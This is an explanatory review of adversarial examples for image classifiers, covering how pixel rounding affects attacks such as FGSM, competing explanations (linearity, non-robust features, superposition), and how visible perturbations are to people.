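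One argument for this practice comes from the report on the 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition, which let attackers choose the exact 32-bit values that entered the network. The report suggests that a real attacker might upload a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly. Bonnet and colleagues reply that such an attack would exploit the software that opens the file, not the classifier, and that an attacker with this much power would have no reason to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A white-box attacker can compute anything on their own copy of the network, but the result must still reach the real system in a format it accepts, and the attacker must change the image before the system crops or resizes it. Bonnet and colleagues add that the simplest defence against most published attacks would be to check whether the pixel values are whole numbers.

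The effect of rounding on FGSM is easy to calculate. The clean pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding the altered image is the same as rounding the perturbation. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, apart from clipping, and the outcome depends only on ε in grey levels:

- If ε is below 0.5, every change rounds to 0 and the file is identical to the clean image.
- If ε is between 0.5 and 1, every change becomes a full grey level. An ε of 0.51 almost doubles.
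- If ε is a whole number, rounding changes nothing.

Other attacks change some pixel values more than others, so rounding deletes some changes and enlarges the rest. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that, in images of 299 by 299 pixels, rounding on average shrinks a perturbation in a random direction if its root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 grey levels. Very small perturbations disappear. Rounding weakens the strongest attacks most, because they are designed to find the smallest change that works.

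### Rounding that keeps the attack working

Bonnet and colleagues then looked for a better way to produce whole numbers. Their method takes the output of any attack and rounds each pixel value either up or down. Always rounding towards the clean image keeps the perturbation small, but it returns the clean image itself whenever all the changes are below one grey level. Always rounding in whichever direction is better for the attack changes many pixel values unnecessarily.

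The method therefore weighs the two goals against each other. It computes one new gradient, g, at the attacked image. The quantity it differentiates is the confidence in the true class minus the confidence in the wrong class that the attack was heading for, so the attacker wants it to fall below zero. For each pixel value, the method picks the whole-number change e that minimizes

e² + λ · g · e,

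where e² is the cost in distortion, g · e is the estimated effect on the difference in confidence, and λ sets how much the effect counts. If an attack raised a pixel value by 0.4, the options are e = 0, with a total of 0, and e = 1, with a total of 1 + λg. The method raises the value by a full grey level only if λg is below −1, so only the pixel values with a strong effect change. It then searches for the smallest λ at which the network really does give the wrong label. On ImageNet photographs this takes at most 18 runs of the network.

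They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from the 2017 competition and three versions of ResNet, a common family of image classifiers. For each photograph, they tried many values of ε and recorded the smallest distortion that fooled the network. Distortion is again the root-mean-square change, measured here in grey levels. For FGSM without rounding, it equals ε.

On the smallest network, ResNet-18, FGSM with ordinary rounding had almost no effect when ε was below half a grey level. From half a grey level to one, it fooled the network on almost all photographs, exactly as it did with ε = 1. The new method made distortions between zero and one grey level possible again. It was about as effective as FGSM without rounding, and at a distortion of 0.4 its success rate was 10 percentage points higher. If no value moves by more than one grey level, a distortion of 0.4 means that only 16% of the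 pixel values change.

ResNet-50, a deeper network, was harder to fool with plain FGSM, which needed an ε above one grey level to reach a 90% success rate. With the new rounding, FGSM passed 90% at a distortion of 0.5. The new rounding therefore repairs the damage from rounding and also drops changes that contribute little. This is consistent with Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's finding that FGSM needs correct signs for only a minority of the pixel values.

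If the panda's perturbation was 0.9 grey levels, rounding would have turned it into exactly one. FGSM at one grey level fooled ResNet-18 on nearly every photograph, so a saved version of the panda could plausibly have fooled GoogLeNet too, although these results don't prove it for that photograph and network.

The third network was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Fooling it took much larger perturbations, and its accuracy on clean photographs was only 69.1%, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Bonnet and colleagues show four photographs that they attacked with projected gradient descent, chosen because the perturbations against this network are visible. Saving the attacked images as PNG files restored the correct label for all four on the ordinary ResNet-50 and for three on the adversarially trained one. The saved images for the adversarially trained network still differed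 from the originals by 7 to 12 grey levels on average, so large perturbations can evidently be fragile too, probably because the attack had stopped just past the point where the label changed. With the new rounding, all eight images stayed adversarial.

### How much other attacks lose

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats rounding as a minor problem. Its attack searches for very small perturbations and rounds them at the end, which "will slightly degrade the quality of the adversarial example". If that loss of quality matters, the attacker can repair the image by changing one pixel value at a time. Carlini and Wagner point out that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is 25.5 grey levels, so half a level more or less hardly matters.

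Bu and colleagues found much larger losses when they ran 20 public attack and verification tools with default settings and converted the results to whole numbers. Fourteen of the tools lost some of their successes. Four of the attacks show the range:

| Attack | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
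| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 version | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |

Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between tools is rough because the datasets, networks and goals differ. FGSM's small loss clearly came from rounding, since an ε of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels and setting it to exactly 76 removed the loss completely. No other affected tool had such a simple remedy. Carlini and Wagner's pixel-by-pixel repair also worked well when Bu and colleagues tried it on MNIST. Bu and colleagues mention many complaints from GitHub users that their adversarial examples stopped working after being saved, and attribute these failures to rounding.

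However, even the smallest changes that survive rounding can fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The result is a valid image file in which no value differs from the original by more than one grey level. This constraint is stricter than allowing every value to move one level in either direction, because flipping the lowest bit can only raise an even value or lower an odd one.

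Newer networks are also vulnerable to attacks that produce valid images. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) reports success rates for projected gradient descent with an L2 budget, followed by conversion to whole-number pixel values. The attack fooled ResNet-50 in 97.2% of cases and EfficientNet-b0, which is newer and more accurate, in 88.0%. For an EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial examples to improve its accuracy, the success rate was 71.8% and the average perturbation was 38% larger than for ResNet-50.

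Some researchers have tried coarser rounding as a defence, reducing each pixel to a small set of allowed values before classification. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found that this works on simple data such as MNIST but fails against strong white-box attacks on more complicated images. They argue on theoretical grounds that it is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets.

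JPG compression changes pixel values more than rounding does, but it also helps only against small perturbations. Dziugaite and colleagues saved their FGSM images as JPG files at quality level 75. For perturbations of 1/255, OverFeat's average confidence in its original label recovered from below 15% to just over 40%. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference. When they shuffled the changes made by compression among the pixels, the confidence didn't recover, so adding noise of the same size isn't enough. They describe adding the perturbation after standardizing the pixel values, which makes its size in grey levels uncertain here too. If the 1/255 perturbation was actually smaller than half a grey level, rounding alone could explain much of the recovery.

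## Why many tiny changes can add up to a wrong answer

Changing one pixel value by one grey level hardly affects a classifier's scores, but FGSM changes all the pixel values at once and picks each change so that the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is enough to explain why adversarial examples exist. Their argument, known as the linear explanation, is still the usual starting point, but critics have found serious problems with parts of it. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the training data or to the way networks store information.

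### The linear explanation

A perturbation η changes a linear classifier's score, w·x, by w·η. If every ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, each pixel value contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

ε · m · n,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the mean size of a weight. The max norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixel values there are, but the change in the score grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography": the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, even if the image contains other, much stronger patterns.

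Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, the average change in the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε · m · √n when all the weights are equally large. In the earlier example of a logistic classifier with 784 pixels, the aligned change was 3.92, while the typical random change is 0.1 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.14. The clean image's score was 3, so a random change would have to be more than 21 times its typical size to change the label. The ratio of the aligned change to the typical random change is √n, which is 28 here and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The ratio is smaller if the weights differ in size.

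This explains why Szegedy and colleagues needed random noise far stronger than adversarial perturbations to cause errors on MNIST, and why random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with two kinds of random noise, each changing pixel values by up to 0.25. FGSM then caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

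A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, so the argument needs evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly near real images. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores against ε. The scores rose and fell in long straight segments, and the network gave the same wrong label over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples might be scattered like the rational numbers among the real numbers, very rare but close to every image. If they were, a slightly longer step should often reach a correctly classified image again. However, the plot covers only one digit, and a maxout network is piecewise linear by design, so only the length of the segments is informative.

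By contrast, the radial-basis-function (RBF) network's average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on the FGSM digits it misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave several models images of random noise and counted any confidence above 50% as an error. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of these images and a linear softmax classifier on 59.8%, but the RBF network made none. This is what the linear explanation predicts, because a linear score keeps growing as an image moves away from the training data. However, the RBF network still misclassified more than half of the FGSM digits, so the linear explanation accounts better for the models' confidence in their errors than for the errors themselves.

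### Larger images and tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean score also grows with n. If the constant in the 784-pixel example is zero and we replace every pixel with four copies, each with the original pixel's weight, FGSM changes the score by 15.68 instead of 3.92. But the clean score also rises from 3 to 12, so the attacker needs the same ε as before.

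They confirmed this on real digits, with two linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s. One used the original 28 by 28 pixel images and the other used versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of the clean digits. To fool them on 99% of the digits, the perturbations needed an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of pixels gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels didn't help the attacker.

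This weakens the claim that high dimension by itself makes linear classifiers vulnerable, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random noise. If the clean score grows with n and the effect of random noise grows only with √n, random noise is less likely to change the classification of a larger image, while an attacker still needs the same change per pixel.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without any adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and to weight the pixels on the right about equally. An attacker can change its answer only by turning the right half from black to a fairly light grey, which people would notice. Linearity is therefore not sufficient for adversarial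 examples, because the weights must also respond to something that people overlook.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples to the position of the decision boundary, the surface that separates the classes. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Along the directions of low variance, the boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the images without misclassifying any of them. Suppose each image has two pixels, x₁, which is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and x₂, which is almost always 0. A classifier with the score x₁ and one with the score x₁ + 10x₂ give nearly all images the same labels. Fooling the first by changing x₁ requires a change of more than 1, but changing x₂ by slightly more than 0.1 can fool the second.

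The boundary can tilt with very little loss of accuracy. For normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels.

They argue that overfitting causes the tilt. When they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, a suitably regularized classifier, which accepts some training errors to keep its weights small, tilted by only 3 degrees. Without regularization, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible, grainy perturbations like the one in the panda example could now fool it. The perturbations that fooled linear classifiers had previously been clearly visible and had looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. On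 MNIST, a common rescaling of the data produced a classifier that had a test error of only 1.5% but could be fooled by a change of about 10⁻¹⁸.

Tanay and Griffin suspect that overfitting also explains the adversarial examples of deep networks, but they tested only linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that overfitting can't easily explain why separately trained models often give the same wrong label. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends Tanay and Griffin's idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance.

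### Linear regions along the FGSM direction

Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses between regions. They used it to test what they consider the core assumption of the linear explanation, that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in the same region.

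They found that the clean image and the FGSM image lay many regions apart. In one comparison, FGSM lines typically crossed more regions than random lines of the same length, with a median ratio of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more regions than the random one. The gradient at the clean image also differed from the gradients along the line to the FGSM image, with an average error of more than 250%.

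The region counts are evidence against only a strict version of the linear explanation. As Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge, a path through many regions can still be almost straight if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The gradient error is stronger evidence, because it means FGSM's linear approximation is a poor estimate of how the network's output will change. But this error doesn't explain why FGSM still works so often. One possible reason is that the gradient grows along the path but mostly keeps its signs, which an average error can't distinguish from a change of direction.

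Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones for the same change in the input. These networks are more linear and harder to fool, which counts against the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. But a linear function with a gentle slope is robust, so a network's steepness may matter more than how linear it is.

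### How steepness depends on the number of inputs

FGSM raises the linearized loss by ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, examine how this quantity depends on the number of inputs. Engineers usually draw a network's initial weights at random and make them smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. In a single linear unit with n inputs, a typical weight has a size of about 1/√n. An aligned perturbation then changes the output by about

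ε · (1/√n) · n = ε√n.

The formula ε · m · n still holds, but m shrinks as n grows, so the effect grows with √n and not with n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same is true of deep networks under these assumptions:

- The network passes signals forward through layers of ReLU units, and the ReLUs block half of the signals regardless of the weights.
- The weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
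- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights within one unit are uncorrelated.
- Every pixel value is connected to the output through the same pattern of layer sizes, which is approximately true of convolutional networks.

Under these conditions, each derivative shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and ‖g‖₁ grows in proportion to √n, whatever the number and type of layers. The proof covers untrained networks without residual connections, the shortcuts between layers that ResNets use.

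Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the result holds after training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying pixels to fill the space, and training similar networks on each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √n, which rose eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. The networks became more vulnerable as the images grew, although their accuracy on clean images didn't depend on size. Strong adversarial training weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

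This seems to contradict Tanay and Griffin, who found that enlarging images of digits made them no easier to attack. The weights probably explain the difference. Their linear classifiers had smooth weights that resembled the digits, so the clean score grew along with the effect of the attack as the images got larger. Random weights don't resemble the image, so the clean score stays about the same and extra pixels help the attacker. Training evidently leaves some of this randomness in place. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found larger gradients on test images than on training images, and suggest that networks partly revert to their initial behaviour away from the training data.

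They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods for reducing vulnerability. Whichever method they used, the average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable a network was. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of the range, or about 1.3 grey levels. For changes this small, the size of the gradient accounts for most of the vulnerability, even against attacks that take many steps.

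### A proof that one step is enough

A steep gradient at the clean image doesn't guarantee that a full step succeeds, because the gradient may change on the way. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that it does succeed for networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)).

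Here k is the number of hidden units, ψ is the non-linear function in each unit, and the label is the sign of f(x). Every entry of the weight vectors w comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, and each a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √n, so a typical entry has size 1.

The attacker adds a multiple of the plain gradient, η∇f(x), with the sign of η opposite to that of f(x). The first theorem covers functions ψ that are not constant, have a limited slope and have no sudden changes of slope. For any chosen failure probability γ, a suitable step changes the label with a probability of at least 1 − γ if

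k ≥ C₁ log³(1/γ) and n ≥ C₂ log(k/γ) log(1/γ),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on ψ. The length of the perturbation is at most another constant times √log(1/γ), however large n is. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the input has a length of 388, but the length of the perturbation doesn't grow with the image. A second theorem covers ReLU units. It requires at least on the order of n log² n hidden units, and also an upper limit on their number that is somewhat below exponential in n.

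The proof depends on three facts that hold with high probability. The output f(x) is of order 1, the gradient has a length of order 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √n. The function is therefore nearly linear over such distances, and a step of constant length is enough to change the output's sign. A ReLU network of this kind has many linear regions, but nearby regions have very similar slopes. Counting regions, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did, therefore can't refute the linear explanation by itself.

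Bubeck and colleagues say their theorems confirm Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis theoretically. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to a broader class of non-linear functions. But these theorems apply to networks with random weights, and adversarially trained networks can resist a single step. The first two theorems also use the plain gradient and measure the perturbation by its L2 norm, so they don't directly cover FGSM. Since a random network has learned nothing, they also don't show how a trained network's sensitive directions relate to the data.

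### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier is sensitive to small perturbations because small patterns actually help it predict labels. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the most damaging change the budget allows to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails this test.

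A simple calculation connects this idea with the linear explanation. Suppose each of 784 pixel values, measured from a common midpoint, averages 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.2. One pixel value alone identifies the class only 54% of the time. The sum of all 784 values has an average of 15.68 in one class and −15.68 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5.6, so its sign is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers every pixel value by 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, shifts the average of the first class to that of the second. The sum is both highly predictive and very easy to reverse because many tiny effects add up.

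Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by deliberately mislabelling a training set:

1. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and chose a target class at random, for example "cat".
2. They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier label the image "cat".
3. They saved the altered image with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
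4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on the altered images and their new labels.
5. They tested the new classifier on unmodified images with the correct labels.

The new classifier achieved good accuracy, although almost every label in its training set would look wrong to a person. It couldn't have learned the classes from the visible animals, because they had no systematic relation to the labels. In a second version, the original class determined the target, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A classifier that relied on visible features would then label a clean dog "cat", but training on these images also led to good accuracy on the original task. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment and also finds that networks can learn non-robust features when the visible ones indicate a different class.

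The perturbations must therefore contain something that also occurs in clean images of the target class. This suggests that overfitting isn't the only cause of adversarial examples, because the quirks of one training set shouldn't help a model classify new images.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with unrelated images and altered them until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the real training images. This kept the features that the robust network used and made others uninformative. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the dataset contains, not only on the training method.

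Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. They cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful about clean images.

### More features than units

Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in the network's internal representation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Superposition means a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of unit activations. There can be only as many perpendicular directions as units, so the features overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features so that the interference adds up. The arithmetic is the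 same as in the linear explanation, with overlapping features in place of pixel values.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy model trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. When features are rarely active, the model stores more of them and superposition increases. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked each model with one gradient step, using an L2 budget of 10% of the average input length, and measured the reconstruction error.

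Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and superposition. One weakness of the first result is that changing how often features are active also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make models with more superposition look more robust, not less.

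Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, so the test on ResNet-18 was indirect. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few features out of a long list. With the same number of active features, the reconstructions were more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. This shows at most that robustness affects superposition in a real network, not that superposition causes vulnerability there.

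Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features for clean and attacked images, using both FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD):

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD almost triples the number of active features in the last stage, as the superposition account predicts, but FGSM increases it by less than 2%. If interference builds up from layer to layer, a single step seems to involve little of it, so this evidence for the account is weak for FGSM in particular.

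### Predicting attacks from interference

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the attacks themselves in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their synthetic task, each input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. The researchers used the directions of the classes in this compressed space to calculate the best perturbation for each change of label, then compared these perturbations with the ones PGD found.

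The two directions agreed closely. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This is not very surprising, because in a linear network the calculated direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients. A more informative result is that, in networks with as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct label.

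Superposition could also explain why some attacks work on several models. When features in the training data were strongly correlated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When the features were uncorrelated, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks worked on both networks.

Stevinson and colleagues then studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer before the final class scores. For an attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car, they predicted from the final weights alone how the scores of the other classes would change. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. The 2-dimensional case is also unusual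 because the compression reduced clean accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%.

Without a narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the representation shrank from about 29 effective dimensions to 6. These figures describe the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

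### Do the accounts compete?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links superposition to non-robust features. It uses the same kind of toy model, with 20 units and 100 features, of which 30 are strong and 70 are weak. The strong ones stand for robust features and are 30 times as large as the weak ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained model dropped the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. At the two highest levels, an ordinarily trained model kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, so the model has fewer features to store.

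The toy model's design makes this result likely. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 with these amplitudes, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The budget is therefore several times the change needed to erase or imitate any weak feature. The model also only reconstructs its input, so none of its features are useful for predicting a label, which Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires them to be.

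In each account, an attack combines many small effects, and the accounts are largely compatible. Near-linear behaviour lets an attacker find a harmful direction with one gradient, while the data and the network's internal arrangement help determine which directions are harmful. The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that this depends on the feature, the data and the perturbations the attacker may use. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether it overlaps with features that matter for the decision.

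An experiment could separate these views by keeping the images and labels fixed, including some predictive but fragile features, and changing only the amount of superposition. If a network with enough room for every feature remained just as vulnerable, the data would be the main cause. If it became robust while still using the fragile features, the main cause would be superposition. The synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues can't settle this, because it counts an attack only if the evidence still favours the original class, which rules out fragile features. A classification task with planted features, like Elimadi's, could settle it. Nobody yet knows how to control superposition directly in real networks, which is an obstacle to running the experiment on them.

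The mislabelling experiment would need to be changed to provide another test, because Gorton and Lewis also expect the original version to work. In their view, the perturbations consist of interfering combinations of useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Researchers could similarly sort adversarial examples by how closely they follow one network's interference pattern, then train new networks on each group with the wrong labels. A network with a different internal arrangement should learn little about clean images from any group produced by interference alone.

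## How alike the clean and the adversarial image look

Researchers usually say that an adversarial example looks like its clean image, which can mean three things. The pixel values may differ only slightly, people may be unable to see any difference, or people may give both images the same label even if they see a difference. The panda perturbation, at about one grey level, probably fits all three. The MNIST digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered with ε = 0.25 fit only the last. Elsayed and colleagues call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition.

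### Why researchers use norms instead of asking people

Attackers limit the norm of a perturbation because a program can compute it almost instantly, while one experiment may produce thousands of altered images, too many to ask people about. Researchers hope that nobody will notice a change if the limit, ε, is small enough, and a change that nobody notices can't alter the label people give.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that measured perturbations with pixel norms. In about a fifth of the 27, the researchers assumed without evidence that these norms match human perception. In half, they used the norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

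A limit on the norm of a perturbation can exclude images that look like the original and admit images that look different. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show small photographs of a dog and a horse, slightly rotated and shifted. They look much like the originals, but nearly all of their 3,072 pixel values have changed, and the max norm of the change is at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defence against small perturbations may therefore fail against a slight rotation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see, even though the norm of the change is small.

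### What common budgets amount to

Engineers who compress images often measure a change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It compares the full range from black to white with the root-mean-square change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB), so higher values mean smaller changes. For pixel values from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE),

where MSE is the mean of the squared changes. When FGSM moves every pixel value by ε, the MSE is ε², which gives

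PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(1/ε).

Each doubling of ε lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

| ε in grey levels | ε on a scale from 0 to 1 | PSNR | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 48 dB | Roughly the panda |
| 4 | 0.016 | 36 dB | |
| 8 | 0.031 | 30 dB | A common budget for CIFAR-10 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 24 dB | Some attacks on ImageNet photographs |
| 32 | 0.125 | 18 dB | The experiment on people by Elsayed and colleagues |
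| 64 | 0.25 | 12 dB | FGSM on MNIST |

Ordinary lossy compression typically leaves photographs with a PSNR of 30 to 50 dB, so a budget of 8 grey levels puts an image at the lower end of the quality people accept every day. But PSNR is only the L2 norm in other units, so it doesn't depend on where the changes are or what pattern they form.

With the MNIST budget of 0.25, the change can be obvious and still leave the label intact. If the strokes have the value 1 and the background 0, the strokes stay at 0.75 or above after FGSM and the background stays at 0.25 or below. People see grey speckles, but the gap between ink and paper is still at least half of the full range. A program could recover the clean digit exactly by setting every value above 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0. Clipping also makes the change smaller. If half of the changes point outside the valid range, clipping removes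 them, which halves the MSE and raises the PSNR from 12 to 15 dB.

### Smooth sky, fur and the cost of changing every pixel

A perturbation of the same size ε can be invisible in one part of a photograph and obvious in another. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels have almost the same value. With ε at 8 grey levels, FGSM raises some of them and lowers others, so two neighbours can differ by 16 levels, and the sky looks grainy. In fur, neighbours may already differ by 30 levels or more, and viewers can't easily tell the added noise from the hair, an effect vision scientists call masking. Elsayed and colleagues observed that small perturbations can look stronger in dark regions.

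FGSM changes smooth sky as much as textured fur, and it uses the full ε even when half would be enough to change the label. Attacks that minimize distortion change the image less. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues needed a distortion of about 0.06, which corresponds to 24 dB. That is 12 dB better than FGSM at ε = 0.25, although the networks differed.

*Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) compared FGSM with L-BFGS on ImageNet photographs, using AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a third network. FGSM spread its noise evenly over the photograph, while L-BFGS concentrated it on the object. Both kinds of noise became visible when the average change reached about 15, apparently in grey levels. At that point, the largest single change was about 100 for L-BFGS but still 15 for FGSM. However, L-BFGS caused more errors for the same average change, so it can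 usually reach a given error rate with noise that is less visible.

The threshold of 15 is a rough estimate, because Luo and colleagues looked at a few hundred images themselves instead of testing participants. Even when they allowed slightly visible perturbations, the correct label remained among each network's top five predictions for 10% to 20% of the photographs. At least with these two attacks, some photographs had no adversarial version that people would overlook.

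### When people notice the noise

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a perturbation of the panda photograph had to be before people noticed it. Participants started with the clean image and pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation, which followed the FGSM direction for Inception v3, until they just noticed a difference. They could return to the clean image at any time. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. The median participant noticed the change when it averaged about 4 grey levels per pixel value, or 36 dB. The original panda perturbation was about a quarter of that size, so most of these people would probably have missed it, even in a saved file.

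This threshold is much lower than the estimate by Luo and colleagues, partly because switching between two versions of an image makes small differences easier to see. Someone checking pictures on a website usually has no clean version to compare them with.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested whether 330 people could spot perturbed images without a clean version beside them. Each participant judged 50 photographs, made up of ten birds each shown clean and with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Participants did poorly at the two smallest budgets, but spotted most perturbed images at 4 grey levels and more than 80% at 8. They had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand, so they knew what to look for.

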